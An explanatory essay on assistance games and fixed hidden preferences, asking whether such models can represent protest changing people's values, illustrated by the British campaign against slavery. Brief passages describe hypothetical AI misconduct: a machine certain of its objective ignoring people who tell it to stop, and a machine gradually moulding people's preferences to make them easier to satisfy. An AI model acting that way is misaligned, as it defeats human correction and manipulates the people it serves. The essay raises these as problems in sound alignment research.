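# Fixed hidden preferences and protest as a cause of moral change

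## What does it mean to treat human values as a fixed hidden quantity?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine must infer the goal from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the model in 2016 as a formal account of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want, and it has since become a leading formal proposal for safe AI. Assistance games belong to preference learning, a broader family of methods that infer what people want from their choices, ratings, words or other behaviour.

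The standard version of the model treats what people want as a constant that is hidden from the machine and that nothing during the game can change. Many historians and philosophers, however, hold that movements such as abolition and women's suffrage changed what people valued. The model can represent a protest that reveals a value people held all along, but not a protest that gives people a value they did not have before.

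### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a human and a robot. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of watching an agent and inferring the reward it pursues.) The game has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
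- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, fixes how much every outcome is worth;
- a reward function that takes the state, both actions and θ, and pays the same number to both players;
- a starting probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The first state and θ are drawn at random before either player moves. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose an action, collect the shared reward and observe what the other did. The robot begins with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. What people have said or done in the past affects such a robot's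 behaviour only through that state and that belief.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. Alone, she would make two staples, for $1.10. With the robot watching, two staples would lead it to make 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, for a total of $51. So she makes one of each, giving up ten cents on her own move to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped invent the model, gives the full solution in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. She makes two staples only if a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents to her, so a robot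 that sees two staples can rule out every higher value of θ.

Later work made the game easier to solve but kept its structure. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) restated the game with an objective that only the human knows, and stressed her incentive to behave informatively. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational, but she alone still knew the reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) again starts from a single θ that the human observes and the robot must infer.

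### Three assumptions about θ

The 2016 definition describes the parameters as "static" and observed only by the human, and they are drawn at the start of play. The model therefore rests on three assumptions, which people often treat as one even though each can fail while the others hold.

One assumption is that θ exists before anyone acts. Russell imagines a school-leaver whom a careers adviser asks to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner. She may have no preference until she has to choose. If she forms one while choosing and keeps it for life, her preference is constant and she knows it, but it didn't exist beforehand. Russell thinks there usually is an answer to find. He argues that if she could watch full-length films of both possible lives, she could say which she preferred.

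The model also assumes that θ stays constant. Someone may want a loud city at twenty and a quiet village at sixty, even if she knows what she wants at each age and the whole course of her tastes was settled at birth. Relaxing this assumption alone does not let anyone shape another person's preferences. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a different preference in every round but fixes the entire sequence before play begins.

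Finally, the human in the game already knows θ. Russell's counterexample is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tried one. His genes may already determine whether he would like it, and a machine could learn the answer before he did. He thinks this kind of ignorance does no harm to his programme, and researchers have already built versions of the game in which people are still learning their own preferences.

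A speech at a rally can help listeners notice what they already wanted, lead them to form a view on something they had never considered, or turn them against a practice they used to approve of. A model that drops only the assumption that people know what they want can represent a listener who notices something about herself, but not one who changes her mind about what matters.

### Why Russell wants the machine to be uncertain

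The case for a hidden θ starts from a criticism of ordinary AI design, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People are bad at writing down objectives. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. A machine that treats its objective as certain would also, Russell writes, "ignore humans jumping up and down" and screaming at it to stop, because their behavior can't give it any new information about that objective.

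He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He illustrates the benefit with a robot, Robbie, that could book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely.

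- Booking at once has an expected value of +10.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Explaining the plan and letting Harriet decide is worth +18. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel and switch Robbie off, for 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she would let it go ahead, for an average of +30.

Robbie gains 8 by leaving the off switch in her hands. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved more generally that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. The gain from deferring is the expected benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off or the expected harm it would risk by acting at once, whichever is smaller. In the hotel case these are 18 and 8.

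The result requires a competent human as well as an uncertain machine. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people of limited rationality and finds that the robot must still be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch enabled.

The robot benefits from waiting because Harriet's decision carries information about θ, which matters for the study of protest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose choice is a coin toss unrelated to what she values, and there the robot never does better by waiting. So the robot defers to people because it treats what they do as evidence of a value that already exists. This makes it safer than a machine that cannot take any human input, but that safety depends on the same interpretation of human behaviour that causes trouble when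 values change.

The incentive to defer also fades as the machine learns. Russell calls this benign if the machine is converging on the truth, since it would then do what Harriet wants anyway, but dangerous if the machine ruled out the truth at the start. A robot certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12, will become sure that the figure is 25. In Russell's next example, she values them at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, which a robot that considers only single numbers can never learn. His remedy is to give every logically possible preference some probability from the start, though he knew of no working system that did so for an unlimited range of preferences. One could keep θ constant by having it specify what paperclips are worth to Harriet on each day of the week, but whether the same method covers every change of values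 is a harder question.

### What Russell says about preferences that change

Russell believes that preferences change. He introduces stable preferences as an "idealization" and notes that nobody is born with the preferences they have as an adult. Later in the book he says that no sensible person today would want the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slave economy and gladiators. He writes that moral standards evolve as civilisation "progresses—or drifts, if you prefer", and that later generations may find present attitudes to animals repulsive.

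Moral change is a change in what a society treats as right or wrong, in either direction, so a society that came to accept slavery would have undergone moral change. Moral progress is moral change that is an improvement by some stated standard.

Russell also separates preference change from what he calls preference update, in which Harriet learns more about preferences she already has. Both differ from a change of belief, which concerns the facts about the world rather than how she ranks outcomes. A diner who gives up veal after learning how farmers keep the calves may have always disliked cruelty and changed only her beliefs. Her neighbour, who always knew how the calves were kept but only now objects, has changed a preference. If both stop buying veal, their purchases alone don't show which of them changed a preference.

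Russell sees two problems with preference change. It is unclear whether a decision should serve the preferences a person has when she makes it or those she will have afterwards. And someone who now prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo an experience that will make her prefer B. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the first problem as a choice between helping the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average over time. He adds that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does for those in power. He thinks forbidding all influence would not work, because any useful machine changes people's experiences and therefore their preferences.

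He tentatively suggests that machines should learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about which ways of changing one's preferences are acceptable. He favours "preference-neutral" processes, such as travel or wide-ranging debate, whose effect nobody can predict in advance. Protest doesn't fit this description well, because a campaigner knows which way she wants opinion to move. He advises "extreme caution" about machines deliberately engineering preferences on a global scale.

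Russell responds to the worry about fixity by saying that his principles handle change naturally, since they direct machines to serve "the current preferences of current humans". That purpose is clear, but the 2016 game does not achieve it, because its preference parameter is drawn once and never redrawn, so the current value cannot differ from past ones.

### The same θ at a larger scale

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of the game, with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan. The plan is θ, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with the right block for each. The program draws it from a collection of houses at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. Placing or removing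 a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. One output of the assistant's neural network predicts θ by giving a probability for each type of block in each cell.

The method worked in tests with simulated and human players. The assistant built about 27 per cent of the structure when paired with a simulated player on houses it had not seen in training, and it cut the player's building actions from roughly 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation.

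One episode contains something like a small protest. The assistant builds the walls too high, the player knocks out a block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. That is a good response to a player with a blueprint, and the players whose games served as training data had one, since they saw a transparent image of the finished house laid over the screen. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way, using a written description of the user's task as θ and a second language model to judge whether the conversation accomplished it. If the user came to want something different halfway through, the second model would still score the conversation against the original description.

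### What a protest can do in the model

The objection is that a protest in a standard assistance game can change the machine's estimate of θ but not θ itself.

Suppose a machine weighs two hypotheses about a town, that its people accept some practice or that they oppose it, and starts with even odds. Ten quiet years pass, each four times as likely if people accept the practice as if they oppose it. The odds of acceptance are now 4^10, or about a million, to one. Then, within a single season, a march persuades the town to oppose the practice, and every following year brings dissent that is four times as likely if people oppose it. After one such year, the odds of acceptance are still about 262,000 to one, and they return to even only after ten. For most of that decade, the machine is nearly certain that people accept the practice, so it has little reason to ask them if asking takes any time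 or effort. Once further dissent tips the odds toward opposition, the machine will conclude that the town had opposed the practice from the beginning and that the quiet years were misleading, because its model treats the town's attitude as fixed and can't represent the change the march caused.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the single human player could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race. But a protest is usually one part of a society trying to persuade another, and a single player who already knows θ has nobody to persuade except the robot. Russell told the editor Nathan Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that he wants a separate model of each person's preferences. This lets a marcher and a bystander disagree, but if each person's θ is constant, the machine can learn about the marcher's preferences from the protest, but the protest cannot change the bystander's.

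In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) objects to the reliance on preferences itself. Following Kant, Wright argues that people can adopt ends for moral reasons, and that a machine that treats their choices only as signs of preference is built on a mistaken view of what kind of agents they are. Protesters do offer reasons, but in the game an argument counts as one more piece of behaviour, useful as evidence about the speaker.

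Letting θ change would answer the objection that human values change. It would not yet explain progress, because in the game θ measures how good an outcome is, and nothing else in the game measures whether one θ is better than another.

Treating human preferences as a fixed quantity θ correctly describes some protest movements. Protests spread facts and show people how many others share their view. Where a movement worked this way, it changed people's beliefs without changing their preferences.

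## In what ways can a protest change what a society appears to want?

A protest can change what a society appears to want in at least six ways, including revealing hidden opinions and spreading facts. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 300 of them seasonal farm workers, and its council bars farm workers from the public swimming pool. Nobody protests for ten years. Then a dozen workers stage a sit-in at the gates, and the next Saturday 300 people march to demand an end to the ban. Any one of the six would be enough to explain the march.

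| Mechanism | Why the 300 marched | Part of the model that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden opinions | They had opposed the ban for years but kept quiet, since each thought nearly everyone else approved of it. | The machine's estimate of θ |
| New facts | They had believed that the workers carried a skin disease, until the workers handed out clinic records that disproved it. | People's beliefs about the world |
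| Costs and norms | They do not mind the ban, but their friends now expect them to march. | The cost of each action |
| Who counts | They are the farm workers, who had always objected in letters that the council ignored. The march forces it to count them. | The weight of each person's θ in the total |
| Missing concepts | The ban had made them uneasy, but they could not say why until the workers called it segregation. | The features that the reward function can mention |
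| Changed values | They knew all the facts and approved of the ban. The sit-in led them to care about treating the workers as equals. | θ itself |

A machine that only counts protesters gets the same evidence in every case. If its model treats people's preferences, θ, as fixed, it can account for hidden opinions without modification. It can account for new facts, changed incentives, newly counted people and new concepts only if its designers included them in advance, and it will always get a change of values wrong.

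### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference she shows others. Preference falsification is publicly stating a preference one does not hold because of social pressure. In Kuran's model, each person considers her reputation and her integrity when she decides which side to support in public. Supporting a side is better for her reputation the more people openly support it, and worse for her integrity the further it is from her private preference.

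In one of his worked cases, everyone publicly supports the government as long as they expect the opposition to have less than 20 per cent support. If some event convinces them that the figure is higher, the people who dislike the government most change sides first. That draws in people with milder objections, until the whole population publicly supports the opposition, even though nobody's private preference has changed. In another case, nobody speaks up even though a fifth of the population privately wants complete change.

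Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed observers. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

A fixed-θ machine will reach the right conclusion about such a society, but how soon depends on what its designers assumed about silence. Suppose the designers in the earlier example had assumed that fear keeps most opponents at home, so that a quiet year is only 1.1 times as likely if people accept a practice as if they oppose it, rather than four times as likely. Ten quiet years would then give odds of about 2.6 to 1 that people accept the practice, rather than a million to one. A single year of open dissent would shift the odds to about 1.5 to 1 that people oppose it. The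 machine would also conclude, correctly in this case, that they had opposed it all along.

In an assistance game, the human acts partly to inform the robot. But Kuran's citizens assume that they are too few to affect the outcome, so they choose a side based only on reputation and integrity. A machine designed to assume that people make their wishes clear will treat their silence as consent.

### New facts

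Protests in Leipzig helped bring down the East German government in 1989. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations held there between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do, and argues that the marches made public some of what had been hidden about how malign the regime was. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argues instead that East Europeans already despised their governments and had misled one another by hiding it, so the marchers discovered how many people agreed with them. Neither account requires anyone's values to have changed.

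The 2016 assistance game cannot represent Lohmann's explanation, because both players always see the true state of the world. A father in the pool town might support the ban because he wants his children to stay healthy and has heard that farm workers carry a disease. A machine that assumes he knows the facts will infer that he wants to keep farm workers out for its own sake. If he then reads the clinic records and joins the march, the machine will have to treat either his earlier support or his later opposition as a mistake. A model with a separate variable for his beliefs can explain both with one constant θ, but its designers have to guess in advance which false beliefs people might hold.

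### Costs and social norms

People sometimes change their behaviour because the consequences have changed, while their values stay the same. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. On her account, a protest can break such a norm by changing those expectations, without changing people's preference to conform if others do.

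Foot-binding in imperial China is a standard example. Agnes Tam notes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that the practice crippled girls for a thousand years, although it was illegal and many parents knew it was cruel. Suppose that sparing her daughter is worth 5 to a mother and avoiding the disgrace of unbound feet is worth 8. She binds the girl's feet. If her neighbours then agree to stop, and avoiding the disgrace is worth only 3, she stops too. A machine that ignores the disgrace will conclude from her first decision that she values bound feet. Her behaviour shows only which of the two matters more to her, so the machine needs independent information about how much one matters to estimate the other.

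Tam doubts that penalties fully explain such norms. Someone alone with an empty plastic bottle may still feel she ought to look for a recycling bin, though nobody would know if she didn't. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Tam describes a norm as a joint commitment that members of a group owe one another, which can override what they individually believe is right. If Tam is right, designers who add only fines and gossip to the model will still misjudge people, because the model also needs a term for loyalty to the group. A new norm would then change what loyalty requires without changing θ, whereas a person who came to care less about her group would have changed her values.

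Expectations alone can make a large difference to turnout. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) makes a related point with a small model in which ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt, and each gains 1 if they succeed. Each person also has a private cost of joining, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and joins only if the chance that her participation is decisive exceeds that cost. Three patterns of behaviour are stable: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of 3.6 per cent, or each joins with a probability of 28.2 per cent. The benefits and the range of costs are the same in all three, so a machine that judged the strength of people's opposition by turnout could reach three different conclusions about the same population.

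### Who counts

A protest can also make those in power take account of people they had ignored. Kuran's model gives each person's public preference a weight, so an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Tam describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's similar account of the American civil rights movement, in which boycotts and road occupations disrupted the routines of white Southerners until the authorities had to negotiate. Anderson adds that protesters give their claims more authority by demonstrating their worth and commitment.

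The standard assistance game has only one human, so it doesn't need to weigh one person's preferences against another's. A version for many people has to combine their preferences, and the simplest way is to multiply each person's gain or loss by a weight and add the results. Suppose that each of the town's 700 permanent residents gains 1 from the pool ban and each of the 300 farm workers loses 4. If each resident has a weight of one, the ban is worth +700 when the workers have a weight of zero and −500 when they also have a weight of one. The total becomes negative once a worker's weight passes about 0.58.

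A machine could therefore know everyone's θ exactly and still enforce the ban. Watching people more closely would not help, because how much a person should count is not a fact about what anyone prefers. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an argument by Baum that a designer who sets rules for how much each person counts is necessarily making a moral choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise finds that social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgements into collective ones, seems unable to settle who has standing.

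More recent work tries to make these choices testable. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes checking AI systems against conditions from social choice theory. One of them, participation, requires that nobody ends up worse off for telling the system her preferences. This would rule out a system that penalised the farm workers for writing letters, but a system that never accepted their letters would pass.

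Protests on behalf of others pose a further difficulty for a machine that adds up preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral concerns, and notes that the preferences a system elicits may match neither. If a resident marches for the workers' sake, adding her preference to theirs counts the workers' interests twice, but leaving it out ignores her reason for marching. Designers could instead let protest increase the weight given to the protesters' preferences, but then 300 supporters of the ban could increase the weight of theirs by marching too.

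### Missing concepts

In 1974 Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two, left her job at a Cornell University physics laboratory because a professor kept touching her and making sexual gestures. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had quit. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the state turned her down. The next year she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group, where every woman had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, and when they needed a name for the subject, someone suggested "sexual harassment" (Clanchy 2023, *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*).

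The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her main example of hermeneutical injustice, in which a person cannot make sense of an important experience, or make others understand it, partly because her group has had too little say in how society interprets such experiences. Some critics doubt that Wood failed to understand what had happened to her. Clanchy points out that she chose to take her problem to a feminist group, which suggests she understood it well enough and lacked only a description the official would accept.

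Machines that learn rewards face a version of the official's problem. Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, and the machine learns the weights. If the only features of a job are pay, hours and commuting distance, no set of weights can represent Wood's actual reason for resigning, and the machine might instead infer that she is unusually fond of free time.

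Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Most learning methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether they have one. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate a second quantity, β, along with θ. Their model assumes that the probability of a human action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on θ. β is zero for someone acting at random and high for someone acting almost perfectly for a given θ. If her pushes make little sense under every θ, the robot's estimate of β falls, which is a sign that its hypotheses are missing something.

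Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning can fail when a robot explains an action fairly well with the features it has and treats the rest as noise, especially if it has many hypotheses. Only a large amount of varied human input will then expose what those features leave out. A complaint like Wood's is easy to dismiss as noise until a room full of women makes it.

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) had people teach the feature by guiding the arm from positions where it was strong to positions where it was absent. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot requests such a lesson whenever β falls below a set threshold. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses features that a person taught badly because she was attending to something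 else. The robot asks her to compare two movements that differ in those features, and tells her what to look for. In simulations with few questions, the robot's improved starting beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. The robot still needs someone to supply a list of candidate features.

Asking helps only if the person can point to what is missing. The benefits official asked Wood for her reason, but her answer did not help him. The women in Farley's group found a name for the problem by comparing many examples, much as the robot learns a feature from many guided movements.

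People can gain a new concept without gaining a new value. In *New Words for Old Wrongs* (2018), as summarised by the Diversity Reading List, the philosopher Ishani Maitra argues that labels such as "sexual harassment" let people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already recognise, but also distort how they understand it. If Maitra is right, and θ covered the older wrong in general enough terms, θ could have stayed constant while the group in Ithaca found a better way to describe what it already condemned.

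A machine restricted to people's existing concepts has the opposite problem. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants only in terms that ants can understand. In one version, the humans are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony but not to develop an antifungal treatment, since ants have no concept of one, and many colonies die. A machine built in 1970 to help employees, using only the concepts that employers and officials then had, might have arranged Wood's transfer or a pay rise without addressing the professor's conduct.

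### Changed values

Protest may also lead people to come to value something for its own sake. To identify such a change, one has to show that a person ranks the outcomes differently while knowing the same facts, facing the same pressures, having the same concepts and considering the same people's interests. Scholars disagree about whether the campaign against the British slave trade changed people's values in this way. Wants can also change because options do, as when a farm worker who had stopped wanting to swim takes it up again once the pool is open to her.

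Suppose a resident of the pool town freely signs a petition to keep the ban every year for ten years. Then she watches the sit-in, comes to see the workers as her equals, and signs a petition to lift the ban every year for the next ten. If a machine allows for random errors in her choices and fits a single θ to all twenty years, its best estimate is that she is indifferent to the ban, because she signed ten petitions on each side. She was not indifferent in any of those years. If the machine also estimates β, the result may show that the model fits her choices poorly, but not whether she changed her mind or the model's list of features is incomplete.

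Designers could in principle write her response to the sit-in into θ beforehand, but they would need to know how she would react to a protest that nobody had yet planned.

Kuran's model lets private preferences change, but the causes lie outside the model. He mentions economic downturns, new methods of production and television, which can show people how other societies govern themselves. A change in private preferences can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself, because people may go on hiding their new opinions. In *Now out of Never* he adds that preference falsification distorts public debate and so affects how private preferences develop. This suggests that a protest can first reveal what some people already thought, and that the open argument that follows can then change what others think.

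### Telling the explanations apart

What the machine should do depends on which explanation is correct. If the 300 marchers had hidden their opposition to the ban for years, lifting it gives them something they already wanted. If they marched only to please their friends, the march is no evidence that any of them wants the ban lifted.

Secret ballots would distinguish some of the cases. A ballot held a year before the march would show 300 opponents if people had been hiding their opinions, and none if the sit-in later changed their values. A ballot held afterwards would show no opposition among people who marched under pressure. To tell new facts from changed values, the earlier ballot would also have to include a question about whether people would support the ban if the workers were healthy.

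Real crowds are harder to interpret because several mechanisms can operate at once. According to *September 25, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, about 5,000 people joined the first Monday march on the city's ring road. The museum puts turnout the following Monday at 20,000. Its *October 9, 1989* reports that 70,000 people came a week later and that the security forces waiting to break up the march withdrew. Lohmann reports that turnout had passed 300,000 by 6 November.

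The crowd had grown sixtyfold in six weeks. It seems unlikely that so many people changed their values so quickly, and a simpler explanation for much of the later growth is that the retreat of 9 October made marching less dangerous. But the retreat also gave people new information about the regime's strength, and each larger crowd showed them how many others opposed it.

Asking the marchers afterwards did not settle the matter. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents. Many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp and his colleagues took this as evidence that people overestimate their influence. Lohmann objected that the answers were equally consistent with an accurate judgement. She also pointed out that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and might have answered differently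 if it had failed. Polls and private writings from before a protest avoid this hindsight problem, but people who feared the consequences may have been no more honest in them than in public.

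## Did the campaign against slavery reveal British values or change them?

In 1780 Britain was a leading slave-trading power, and no popular movement opposed the trade. By 1833 Parliament had banned the trade and voted to end slavery in the colonies. Many Britons already disliked slavery before the campaign began, but the movement still had to persuade them that ending it mattered more than trade and cheap sugar, and that Parliament should weigh the interests of enslaved Africans at all.

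### From the first petition to emancipation

British Quakers, a small Protestant sect, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. The same year, a court heard an insurance claim over the slave ship Zong, whose crew had deliberately drowned 131 captives. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, notes that the case concerned fraud rather than murder. Abolitionists publicized the case.

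In 1787 campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Its main organiser, Thomas Clarkson, travelled more than 35,000 miles around Britain over the following years, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. One petition from Manchester had 10,639 names, which Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* puts at over a fifth of the town's population. A committee in Plymouth drew a plan of the slave ship Brookes showing captives packed side by side below deck, and campaigners in London soon copied it.

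Formerly enslaved people also gave evidence. Ottobah Cugoano published a book against slavery in 1787, and Olaudah Equiano published his autobiography in 1789. Slavers had captured Equiano when he was eleven. He later bought his freedom and, as Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* recounts, exposed the Zong killings.

The House of Commons rejected abolition in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners asked the public to give up sugar grown by enslaved workers, and they organised a new round of petitions. According to the National Library of Scotland, Parliament received 519 petitions in 1792, 185 of them from Scotland. Oldfield's *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (1998) puts the number of signatures that year at 400,000. Ryrie's total of 1.5 million for 1787 to 1791 is hard to reconcile with that figure. Oldfield's is probably more reliable, since it comes from a specialist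 study of the petitions.

This time the Commons voted for gradual abolition by 230 to 85, but the House of Lords blocked it. Opinion was also divided outside Parliament. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* reports that journeymen carpenters in Liverpool, the main slaving port, discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended.

In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt that ended slavery there and created the independent state of Haiti in 1804. Stories of atrocities during the revolt, together with fear of the French Revolution, set the British campaign back by years. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807.

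Most abolitionists had expected slavery to wither once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they began a second campaign in 1823, against slavery itself. Enslaved people rebelled in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara in 1823 and in Jamaica in 1831, less than two years before Parliament passed the Emancipation Act. But the Act forced most of the people it freed into "apprenticeships" with their former owners, which lasted until 1838.

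*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that 20 per cent of the British population over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition by the 1830s. The historian Seymour Drescher's estimate, quoted in *The Movement*, is also 20 per cent but covers only men.

### The case that the values were already there

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote *Moral Capital* to explain why the campaign began in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, he says that dislike of slavery was widespread in Britain by then. In the 1770s American patriots blamed slavery on British merchants, and the British blamed it on American planters. Neither accusation would have made sense unless both sides thought slavery was wrong.

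Brown writes mainly about the gap between holding a value and acting on it. Britons who learned how the slave trade worked were often horrified but did nothing. He compares them with people today who know that farming is cruel to animals and eat meat anyway. He thinks the American Revolution made action possible by splitting the political elite. While the elite was united, almost everyone with power benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. After the split, its members could gain by blaming their opponents for slavery.

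Few abolitionists acted from dislike of slavery alone. Quakers had first turned against slaveholding to restore their own religious discipline, and Clarkson, still in his twenties, hoped to make his name. Brown does not think these other motives made them insincere. But they mean that a person's decision to join the movement reflected several preferences, most of which had nothing to do with slavery.

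If Brown is right, a model with a constant θ can explain much of what happened. In such a model, people's dislike of slavery stays the same while what they stand to gain or lose by acting on it changes. The behaviour of slavery's British defenders fits this account. Tam points out that they mostly avoided questions of justice and argued that the trade was good for the economy. If they had thought the public approved of slavery on moral grounds, they would have had good reason to appeal to that approval.

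Other historians describe a deeper change. Davis, in *Re-Examining the Problem of Slavery in Western Culture*, asks why a few people suddenly saw the horror of an evil "to which mankind had been blind for centuries". Brown, too, says he now gives more weight to new ways of thinking than he did when he wrote his book. An old justification for slavery was that it was a merciful alternative to killing prisoners taken in a just war, but by the mid-eighteenth century people had begun to find this ridiculous. They had also come to admire strong feeling, which earlier generations had tried to control. Someone who used to think her horror at a slave ship was a weakness, but starts to trust it, may come to rank outcomes differently without learning any new facts.

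Enslaved people did not need to be persuaded to oppose slavery. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that they did whatever they could to escape it, alone and together, throughout its history. They ran away, founded hidden settlements and sometimes killed the families that held them. In the Americas, they risked losing an ear or an arm for doing so. He finds it more remarkable that revolts happened at all than that they were rare.

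But wanting to be free is different from wanting nobody to be a slave. Brown describes West African princes who traded in slaves until traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. After being brought to England and returning home, they resumed slave trading. They had always objected to their own enslavement, but apparently not to slavery itself. The demand to abolish slavery everywhere was new in the eighteenth century, and the age-old wish to escape slavery does not fully explain it.

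### The case that contention changed people's minds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose account of the civil rights movement appeared earlier, thinks that abolition involved moral learning. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that right and wrong depend on which principles people can "will together", meaning rules that everyone living under them could accept. Philosophers can't discover this alone, because what other people can accept is partly a factual question.

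People who can impose rules on others tend to confuse what suits them with what is right, and nobody is in a position to correct them. Anderson argues that reasoning alone does not remove this bias, even in well-meaning people. For example, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet demanded equal rights for women at once but wanted to free enslaved people gradually over decades. Tam reports that he imagined mobs of freed people taking revenge, and proposed that their former masters teach them how to use their freedom.

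Anderson's remedy is "contention", her term for the ways people complain about rules, demand new ones and disrupt the old ones. In her account, contention gives the powerful information. For example, enslaved Americans kept escaping to the North while no free workers went south asking for masters, which refuted the claim that slavery was the better life. Contention also prevents the powerful from ignoring that information and carrying on as usual.

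An assistance game can easily represent the information that resistance provides, since an escape is strong evidence of what the person escaping wants. The effect of resistance on the powerful is harder to represent. A slaveholder could know that the people he enslaved wanted to leave and see no reason why that should matter. If their resistance convinces him that it does matter, his own values have changed.

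Anderson's leading example of such a change is John Newton, the author of the hymn "Amazing Grace". He worked in the slave trade for almost ten years from the age of 20, and his conversion to Christianity did not make him leave it (Garaventa Center, 2019). The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises Anderson's account, in which Newton had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. In 1788, more than thirty years after leaving the sea, he published a pamphlet that confessed his part in the trade and described its cruelty.

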